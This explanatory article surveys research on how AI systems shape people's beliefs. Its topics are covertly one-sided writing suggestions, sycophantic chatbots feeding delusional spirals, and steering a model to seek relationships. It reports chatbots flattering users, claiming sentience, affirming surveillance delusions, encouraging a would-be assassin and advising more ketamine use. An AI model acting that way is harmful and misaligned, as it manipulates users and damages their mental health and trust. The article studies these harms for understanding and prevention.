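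People were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side their assistant favoured. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only about 12% whole from the assistant, which suggests they weren't just being lazy. Their own opinions also changed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). These effects are close to the 0.17 that Velez and colleagues found on a similar topic with a secretly one-sided chatbot, although that study used a different comparison group.

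A newer study from some of the same researchers used more divisive questions, including the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments with more than 2,500 people, published in March 2026. When someone began a sentence about the death penalty with "In my view", the AI might suggest continuing that it should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without them.

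That shift is about as large as the one produced by one open conversation about basic income. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed, but it suggests that an AI can change political opinions considerably without saying that it is trying to. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

### Believing what one has helped to write

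Jakesch and colleagues doubted that new arguments in the suggestions could fully explain the AI's influence, because it was already visible in people's first sentences and did not build up as they read more. They also considered whether people had gone along with the assistant to be polite, as the theory that computers are social actors might predict, but the assistant had no persona and people's comments did not suggest that they felt any obligation towards it.

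Their third explanation was that people come to believe what they have helped to write. According to self-perception theory, people with no firm opinion partly work out what they think by observing what they do. For example, someone unsure about the death penalty might accept a suggested half-sentence against it, add a reason of her own, and reread the resulting paragraph. Since nobody forced her to write it, she would conclude that she must be against the death penalty.

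If this is right, writing with the suggestions should change opinions more than reading the same arguments does. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that, in the 2026 study, the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did. This is evidence that the arguments alone did not produce the change.

But people who accepted none of the suggestions also moved towards the AI's position, which is hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory, since they had not adopted any of the AI's words. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Reactive Writers*, for which they interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions. Suggestions appeared within a couple of seconds of a pause, often before people had decided what to say. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant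 recalled. "I'm reading the sentence." People asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of searching their own memories, and many accepted anything they didn't disagree with. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

On this account, the AI slants which considerations come to mind, and people then draw their own conclusions from them. Someone who rejects a suggested sentence about online harassment may still write about harassment. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that people tended to write about the topics in the suggestions, even in passages they wrote entirely themselves. However, the model based its suggestions on what people had already written, so some of the topics probably came from the writers. The two explanations are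 compatible, and researchers have not measured how much each contributes.

### Warnings

Warning people about the writing assistant did not stop their attitudes from shifting, and neither did a disclaimer like ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers: "We told people before, and after, to be careful".

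A more pointed warning has somewhat weakened open persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message that the model was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less effective at correcting the misconception. Because the chatbot was right, the warning left people with less accurate beliefs.

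The two kinds of warning may have worked differently because people who expect hostility from a political opponent can discount what the opponent says. A writer warned about biased suggestions still has to read each one to decide whether to use it, and by then it has interrupted her. No experiment has compared the two warnings directly. People also have trouble recognising the bias that a warning describes. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of participants whose assistant shared their opinion noticed that it was one-sided, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them.

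### How long the changes last

Most of the change in political opinion fades within months.

| Influence | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversation with GPT-4o (2025 experiments) | Full effect | 36–42% of it after one month |
| Open conversation with an AI (2026 experiments) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Open conversation with a person (2026 experiments) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5–10 months, too small to detect |
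| One-sided chatbot on social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks, 0.03 after about nine |

The AI's effect on opinions was still detectable after five to ten months, which makes it unlikely that people had changed their answers only to please the researchers. But its lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

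By contrast, belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months in the original experiment by Costello and colleagues. This may be because people keep hearing both sides of a political question after an experiment ends, while few hear new arguments for an old conspiracy theory, but this is a guess.

It is less clear whether the writing effects last. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session as the writing task, so they could not tell whether the new opinions persisted. Even if the opinions fade, someone who uses the same biased assistant every day could have the effect renewed each session. Eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income produced no sign of a cumulative effect, but people rarely encountered the arguments.

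### From paid experiments to daily use

Experiments on open persuasion measure the effects of political conversations with AI, but few such conversations occur in daily use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of these conversations concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. Almost 6% touched on politics or social issues more broadly.

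The paid experiments may be a better guide to what happens when people do start such a conversation. Participants in the 2025 experiments had to complete only two turns to be paid but continued for seven on average, so they had some interest in the conversation beyond the pay. The experiments still probably overstate the effect of ordinary chatbots, because researchers gave the AI a side to argue and because people who raise politics unprompted are likely to follow it closely and have firmer opinions than the average participant.

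Hidden persuasion could be weaker in daily use than in the eight-week experiment, because Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and steered them towards economic topics, which gave the model more chances to persuade than usual. It could also be stronger, because their instruction to the model was deliberately restrained, and a determined company could train a model to persuade or have it draw on slanted sources.

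Of the three forms of persuasion, writing suggestions depend least on an experimenter to draw people's attention to politics, since anyone who writes about politics with suggestions switched on is already paying attention to it. But the assistants in these studies were instructed to take one side, while the makers of most commercial assistants say their products avoid overtly political content. The everyday influence of commercial assistants therefore depends on how slanted their suggestions are without such instructions, and these experiments did not measure that.

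## Delusional beliefs that grow in long conversations

In the cases that journalists call "AI psychosis", a user brought an idea to a chatbot, the chatbot adopted it, and over weeks the idea grew into a belief that damaged the user's life. In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which side to take, but no one did so in these cases.

"Psychosis" is probably too broad a word for these cases, because it can involve hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that the people affected typically have delusions without those other symptoms. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard American psychiatric manual's definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The conspiracy beliefs that people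 partly gave up after eight minutes of counterevidence were evidently not fixed in this sense.

### Three users

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting on Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by detaching his mind from it. He survived, but on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

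During a long series of conversations with a chatbot, Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that he and another man both eventually suspected their chatbots of flattering them, but the suspicion did not end either man's delusion.

A user in the study by Moore and colleagues wanted a chatbot to keep the same personality across conversations, so the chatbot wrote a message describing a "mythic, poetic, sensuous" character. The user pasted the message into many new conversations and kept refining it. Eventually the chatbot replied that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built a kind of consciousness. The user's own instructions had shaped the replies that seemed to confirm this belief.

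### How each round can feed the next

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this process bidirectional belief amplification. The title of their paper, *Technological folie à deux*, refers to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They argue that a chatbot and a user can fall into a similar pattern, although they do not claim that the chatbot believes anything.

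Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues left him out of lunch on purpose. The chatbot is likely to agree, because training on human feedback tends to reward agreement. It also writes fluently and confidently whether or not it has good grounds for its claims.

The man then gives this reply more weight than it deserves. Confirmation bias makes him notice the parts that fit his suspicion. If he believes the chatbot understands things as a human does, the reply also feels like the independent judgement of a well-informed friend, even though it largely repeats his own interpretation.

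He returns with a stronger version of his suspicion, perhaps that his colleagues are planning to get him fired. A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, and some chatbots also store information from earlier conversations. His original suspicion and the chatbot's agreement with it now shape the next reply. The model adapts its role to fit them, so it tends to agree with the stronger version too.

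Similarly, a man who feels that the chatbot understands him may see less of his friends, who might have told him that nobody meant anything by the lunch. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people who are already isolated and for people with psychosis, who tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations about the missed lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an employee with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six characters, ranging from paranoid to inquisitive. The more paranoia either one expressed, the more the other expressed in its next message. No people took part, so the simulation shows that a language model can adapt to a paranoid partner in an unhelpful way, but not whether people do the same. They also call many aspects of their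 account speculative.

The philosopher Lucy Osler describes the same cases using distributed cognition, the view that people can share thinking with their tools. On this view, a person who uses a shopping list shares the remembering with the list. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; final journal version 2026), Osler argues that people who routinely use AI to think, remember and tell their own life stories share those activities with it too. People usually say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it produces a false statement, but Osler argues that people can also hallucinate *with* an AI. Sometimes the AI introduces an error into the shared thinking, and sometimes the person does and the AI affirms and elaborates it. One of Osler's examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II and received encouragement from a chatbot.

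Chail could also have written his plans in a notebook, but a notebook would not have answered him. Osler thinks AI is unusually seductive because it is both a tool for thinking and an apparent companion who shares the user's view of the world. This argument is about how to describe such cases and does not show how often they occur. It does suggest that checking the chatbot's statements for falsehoods would miss many cases, because the falsehood may have come from the user.

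### How a perfectly rational person could spiral

Dohnány and colleagues' account relies on human failings such as confirmation bias. Chandra and colleagues asked whether a spiral could happen without them. They simulated a user who is undecided about a false claim, for example that vaccines are dangerous, and who revises her confidence exactly as probability theory requires. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

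1. The user voices an opinion. The more confident she is in the false claim, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the false claim.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
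4. The user updates her confidence, assuming that the chatbot picked at random.

Suppose she says she is worried about the flu shot. The day's two facts are that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. The sycophantic chatbot might mention only the allergic reaction.

If vaccines were dangerous, each fact would have a 60% chance of suggesting danger. If they are safe, the chance is 40%. Hearing a fact that suggests danger therefore multiplies her odds on the false claim by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

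| Misleading facts in a row | Odds on the false claim | Confidence in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

Even a chatbot that never invents anything can push her along this path. If she voices the false claim, at least one of the two facts will support it 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time, and a chatbot that always flatters will mention that fact. If she voices the truth, she will hear a misleading fact only when both facts are misleading, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. When her confidence in the false claim is p, the chance that the next fact misleads her is therefore

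0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

At 50% confidence, the next fact has a 40% chance of misleading her, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so she will probably move towards the truth. But once her confidence passes about 71%, the next fact is more likely to mislead her than to correct her. Three misleading facts at the start are enough to raise her confidence above that level.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of a false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that always flattered the user and could invent facts. A chatbot that invented facts at random misled the user less often than one that invented them to please her, so sycophancy caused more harm than false statements alone.

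They then tested two remedies. The first was to restrict the chatbot to true facts. This reduced the number of spirals, but there were still more than with an impartial chatbot, even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. The second was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that she could estimate how much it was flattering her and discount its replies. This also helped a good deal, but her risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Heavier flattery misled her less often because she noticed it. When at least 20% of replies were sycophantic, even both remedies together did not reduce the risk to that of an impartial chatbot. For a user who knew about sycophancy, true facts chosen to please were more dangerous than invented ones, probably because the flattery was harder to detect.

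The remedies don't remove all the extra risk, but what remains can be small. By Bayes' rule, a user who starts at 50% confidence and correctly understands how the chatbot works will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The warning therefore works fairly well for this ideal user. Real people may not discount flattery so accurately, since Torres and Brooks kept spiralling after they had become suspicious. Chandra and colleagues also point out that a small risk could still affect many people when a billion use chatbots.

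The model leaves out much that would protect a real person. Its user learns about the claim only from the chatbot, never from a friend or a newspaper. She also starts out undecided, whereas few people think there is a 50% chance that their universe is false. Chandra and colleagues found that a user who starts closer to the truth spirals less often. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, ordinary sycophantic chatbots brought people with opposite leanings closer together, so a spiral is not the usual result of talking to one. The simulations show that even someone who reasons well can spiral, but they can't show how often this happens.

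### What affected users' chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose messages showed signs of delusion. Many came from a support group called the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to classify each message.

About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages, and attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic, but the definition was broad enough to include summarising what the user had just written, which a good listener also does. Messages with such summaries made up 36% of all chatbot messages.

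Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to send and receive them. The study had no comparison group of unaffected users, so it cannot show which of these features are unusual.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), most of the same researchers then tried to work out who was influencing whom. They built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades as the conversation goes on. The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the person than when it allowed only the person to influence the chatbot.

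A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it exceeded the user's effect on the chatbot. Overall, the chatbot's earlier messages had the most influence on its own later ones. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, while they raised the odds for the user's next message by about half.

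These results suggest that once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, it tends to keep endorsing it to stay consistent with its earlier replies. This changes the emphasis of Dohnány and colleagues' account, because a chatbot that mainly echoed the user would return to normal soon after the user did. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether chatbots can recover from a bad reply as well as whether they avoid giving one.

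However, the analysis shows only that one party's messages help to predict the other's. Both parties may have been responding to the same subject, such as a theory of physics that they discussed for hours. The classification may also have exaggerated the links. The language model that classified each message was also given the three messages before it, which might have made neighbouring messages seem more alike than they were. An experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour would be more convincing, but deliberately reinforcing someone's delusion would be unethical.

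*DelusionEval* (2026) gave current models 677 conversation histories from 18 users affected by delusional spirals and examined how the models continued the conversations. The models still showed behaviours typical of the original spirals, so the problem was not confined to GPT-4o.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

Logs from a support group cannot show how common such conversations are. To study this, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They called a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

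A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also used it to look for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written.

| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
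|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or presents invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI, in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, so it doesn't show that most severe cases led to harm. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

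When Claude distorted reality, it usually validated what the user already believed and rarely invented anything. In some conversations, it answered claims of surveillance by colleagues or intelligence agencies with words like "CONFIRMED", and users then added more details. Most such conversations escalated.

Value judgements followed a steadier pattern, in which people repeatedly asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong and seemed to accept Claude's verdicts, such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". Someone who accepts such a verdict has let the AI judge for them, but their own standards may not have changed. The researchers could detect harm only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, so the lack of detected harm is weak evidence of safety.

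The rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but on a four-level scale, a "moderate" case rated "severe" would fall within that margin. The category is also so rare that a few mistakes in every ten thousand conversations would change the result substantially.

### Why these are not rates of illness

A rate per conversation is a poor guide to the number of people affected. If 10,000 people had 100,000 conversations in total, 76 of these would have severe potential for reality distortion at the rate Sharma and colleagues found. The share of users affected would be 0.76% if each of the 76 involved a different person, but only 0.04% if four people had 19 each. Heavy use by a few people is quite plausible, since the 19 people Moore and colleagues studied averaged 250 conversations each.

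The rating also describes a conversation, so it is not a diagnosis of the user. A user may receive a false answer and ignore it, or may be writing fiction that the model mistakes for sincere belief. The rating can also miss a delusion that grows a little in each of fifty conversations, since it might never look severe in any one of them.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The similarity to the 0.076% for Claude is a coincidence, because the Claude figure is a share of conversations, not users. OpenAI's estimate also does not measure delusions caused by AI. *An Echo Chamber of One* points out that it does not distinguish people who already have these conditions from people whose delusions are associated with a chatbot.

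### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

Delusions have featured new technology for at least a century. Moore and colleagues cite a work from 1919 about the "influencing machine", a delusion in which patients with schizophrenia might describe invisible wires running to their beds. Later delusions featured radio and television. One interpretation is that technology affects what people are deluded about but not whether they become deluded. If so, someone like Torres might have developed a different delusion without a chatbot.

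The content of the recent delusions partly supports this. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports three common themes: revelations about the nature of reality, belief that the AI is sentient or divine, and romantic attachment to it. The psychiatric researcher Hamilton Morrin told the magazine that these mirror long-standing types of delusion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) also casts doubt on the need for a new diagnosis. But old themes don't rule out a new cause, because a chatbot can agree with a user's delusion, unlike a radio that a listener believes is sending him messages.

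Vulnerable people may also be more likely to have such conversations. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm sent to the Human Line Project by the people affected, their relatives or their friends. Delusions were clearly present in 102 of the reports, and the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. The reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis in 32% of cases and a psychotic disorder in 6%.

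Those figures probably understate how many of the people had earlier diagnoses, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about them. Only 9% of reports from relatives and friends mentioned one, compared with 55% of reports from people describing their own experiences. All of the reports came from people who already believed that a chatbot had done harm, and nobody verified them, so Morrin and colleagues say that their study doesn't show how common such harm is or what caused it.

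Some cases involved people with no known earlier illness. According to Longreads, the first case of AI-associated psychosis in a peer-reviewed journal was a woman with no history of psychosis, whom doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, treated. Her lack of history has limited significance, because anyone who develops psychosis for the first time has no history of it.

There are often other possible causes. Torres was taking ketamine, which can alter a person's sense of reality. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a 30-year-old with no earlier psychiatric episodes who sent over 1,400 messages in 48 hours, slept very little, developed grandiose delusions and repeatedly needed hospital treatment. The conversations may have kept this person awake, and the lack of sleep may have brought on the delusions. Or the person may already have been manic, since mania causes both sleeplessness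 and racing thoughts.

Another clue is that, in the reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025, shortly after OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. But the number of users was also growing, and the Human Line Project began collecting these reports in August 2025, when people would have easily remembered events from that spring and summer.

The controlled experiments on sycophancy show that an agreeable chatbot can leave people surer of themselves than a critical one does, which makes it more plausible that chatbots help cause delusional beliefs. But those experiments lasted minutes and mostly concerned everyday decisions and opinions. In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) reviewed related harms, including suicides among teenagers who had used chatbots heavily, and concluded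 that AI's contribution remains uncertain.

A chatbot could also do harm by strengthening a delusional idea that someone already has. Mehta and colleagues note that mild delusional ideas are fairly common among healthy people, and they distinguish illness by how firmly someone holds the idea, how much it occupies them and how much distress it causes. A chatbot that is available all night and keeps returning to the idea could plausibly increase all three. This seems the most likely way for chatbots to contribute to delusional illness, and it fits both the logs and the cases of people with earlier diagnoses. To find out whether chatbots make more people ill, researchers would need to follow a large group of users from before any symptoms appeared, and compare those who talked to a chatbot for hours a day with similarly vulnerable people who did not.

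## Four weeks of talking to an AI that seeks a relationship

Reinforcing someone's delusion for research would be unethical, but researchers can safely ask ordinary adults to talk to a friendly AI and record what changes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes two such trials with 3,534 adults in the UK. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the second, 1,506 people talked to it in one session and answered more questions about a month later.

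Every participant talked to an AI, and the researchers varied how strongly it sought a relationship. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, shows personality, simulates emotion and claims to have had experiences. It tells the user more about itself over time and signals that it is invested in them. A relationship-avoiding AI is formal and impersonal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and gave half of the AIs a memory of earlier conversations.

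### Setting the dose

Developers can make a chatbot friendlier by giving it written instructions, but "be warm" and "be very warm" are not measured steps, and a user can undo them by asking for a different tone. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms the list in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers added to the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, a freely available model from Meta:

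new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The model behaves as usual when λ is 0, strongly seeks a relationship when λ is 1, and avoids one when λ is −1.

The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and one avoiding it, without changing the model itself. Training favoured vectors that made the relationship-seeking reply more likely relative to the other when added, and less likely when subtracted.

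In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how sociable and human-like the model seemed rose roughly linearly with λ, and its replies remained coherent. The researchers could therefore draw a dose-response curve, as in a drug trial. Since equal steps in λ changed the model's behaviour by roughly equal amounts, a bend in the curve would reflect how people responded rather than uneven doses. In simulated conversations, strongly steered models also kept their manner when the user asked them to change it, whereas models with written instructions often did not.

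However, the vector changed the AI's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trials used a narrower range of λ. Some of the effects on people may therefore have come from the AI agreeing with them more.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette that he will barely enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. They measured wanting mainly by asking people each Friday how strongly they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

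The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of the relationship-seeking versions | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the AI was | 0.2 points (not significant) | No clear change |
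| Sadness at parting | 6.0 points | Sadness rose with both, slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points | The feeling faded with both, slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI |

Boredom with the relationship-seeking versions explains only about half of the decline in their lead in engagement ratings. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points between the first and twentieth sessions, while those of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points in total. People were therefore getting used to both styles, and the average loss of enjoyment was small.

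The rise in sadness also has more than one possible explanation. Most of it came in the fourth and final week, when the question was about losing the AI for good rather than taking a break for the weekend. A permanent loss would sadden people more even if their attachment had stopped growing.

At the end of the trial, people rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. Those who had talked to relationship-seeking AI gave ratings 5.8 points higher than those who had talked to relationship-avoiding AI, after adjusting for their answers beforehand. Discussing emotional matters instead of policy raised the ratings by 7.5 points. Kirk and colleagues had this kind of change in preference in mind when they proposed socioaffective alignment. The ratings are self-reports, and nobody checked whether people later sought an AI companion.

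One measure did involve behaviour. After the last task, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. They had also reported much more sadness at parting than those who left at once (66 points against 36), which suggests that the two measures partly reflect the same thing.

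Relationship-seeking AI did not receive significantly more goodbyes on average than relationship-avoiding AI, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. Some goodbyes may just have been polite. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one session. Politeness might explain that rate, but it would not obviously explain the increase. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the single-session and month-long trials, so those who agreed to a month of conversations may have been readier to say goodbye from the start.

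### Why a moderate dose had the largest effect

On most measures of liking and attachment, the effect peaked at λ = 0.5 and was weaker at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people may feel when a robot looks almost human. For example, people may enjoy an AI that makes a joke but be put off by one that describes its childhood. The trials tested only five values of λ, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

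The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that newer ones sought relationships more. The typical 2025 model behaved like their steered model at about λ = 0.3, fairly close to the value with the largest effects. If the trend continued, later models would have been even closer, though users would start to approve less of a model that went too far.

The averages in the table combine the moderate dose with the less effective strong dose, so they may understate the effect of a moderately relationship-seeking AI. But the comparison is with deliberately cold versions, and the difference from an ordinary chatbot would probably be smaller.

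### The people who wanted the AI more and liked it less

Averages could hide people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting. They then grouped participants by whether each trend rose or fell.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

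The researchers say the 23.0% of all participants who became sadder at parting from the AI while liking it less showed signals of dependency. This figure includes people with a cold AI, and the main classification counted any rise or fall, however small.

The figure is also lower than one would expect if liking and wanting were unrelated. Sadness rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so chance would put 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) in this group. Liking and wanting therefore tended to move together, and the existence of the group is weak evidence of dependency. The better evidence is that the group was larger among people who had talked to relationship-seeking AI.

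The researchers express that difference as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one more person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

Their estimate was 23 (unrelated to the 23% in the table), meaning that the risk was 1/23, or about 4 percentage points, higher with relationship-seeking AI than with relationship-avoiding AI. Together with the reported odds, this implies that about 25% of people showed the pattern with relationship-seeking AI and 21% with relationship-avoiding AI. The estimate was 11 when relationship-seeking AI that also discussed emotional matters was compared with relationship-avoiding AI that discussed policy, a difference in risk of about 9 percentage points.

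A smaller number needed to harm means a greater risk. The "harm" here was a pattern in people's ratings, which is much milder than clinical dependence. The statistical evidence for the figure of 23 is borderline, since the researchers tested only for an increase. The evidence for the combination of warmth and emotional conversation is stronger.

### Health and mood

People felt slightly better after talking to relationship-seeking AI than after talking to relationship-avoiding AI, by 2.5 points out of 100, but the boost shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions in emotional health (mainly anxiety, depression and well-being) or social health (mainly loneliness and contact with others), which they scored by combining standard questionnaires. For emotional health, the estimate was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about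 0.05 standard deviations.

The AI's warmth therefore made almost no difference to health over four weeks, though talking to an AI at all might have made one.

The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. To check for harm, the researchers compared both groups with people from the single-session trial. The policy group had better emotional health than the single-session group, and the emotional group had about the same. The emotional conversations may therefore have failed to improve emotional health rather than worsened it. However, this second comparison was not randomised, and it is unclear why discussing policy with an AI should improve anyone's emotional health.

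### Beliefs about AI consciousness

Relationship-seeking AI also changed what people believed about AI in general. Participants rated how conscious AI assistants seem and, separately, whether they really are conscious, have feelings and are aware of themselves. People who had talked to relationship-seeking AI rated AI assistants 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 5 points higher on being conscious than people who had talked to relationship-avoiding AI. Most participants still believed AI is not conscious.

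The relationship-seeking versions of the AI simulated emotions and sometimes claimed to have experiences, so participants heard weeks of what sounded like first-hand testimony. Nobody argued to them that AI is conscious, whereas the chatbots in the conspiracy experiments argued for their claims. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI's claims about its experiences from the effect of its general warmth. A developer could test this with a version that is friendly but never claims to feel anything.

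In the single-session trial, the difference in beliefs about whether AI is really conscious was less than 1 point and not significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the change requires repeated contact. But people in the main trial answered right after their last conversation, while those in the single-session trial answered about a month after their only one. A single session might have changed beliefs for a few days without the trial detecting it. The same applies to the wish for AI companionship, which was also unchanged a month after a single session.

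### Attachment to companion apps

People who choose companion apps can become much more attached than these participants did. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that such users show all four signs psychologists use to recognise attachment: they try to stay close to the companion, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to pursue other goals. De Freitas considers the evidence for the last sign the most tentative.

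In one study that De Freitas describes, Replika users reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. After an update removed Replika's erotic role-play, users' Reddit posts became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health.

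These people had chosen a companion app and kept using it, so their answers can't show how much the app created their attachment and how much it attracted people who attach easily. The steering trials show that an AI's manner can create some attachment in people who did not choose it, but the average effect on sadness at parting was only 6 points out of 100.

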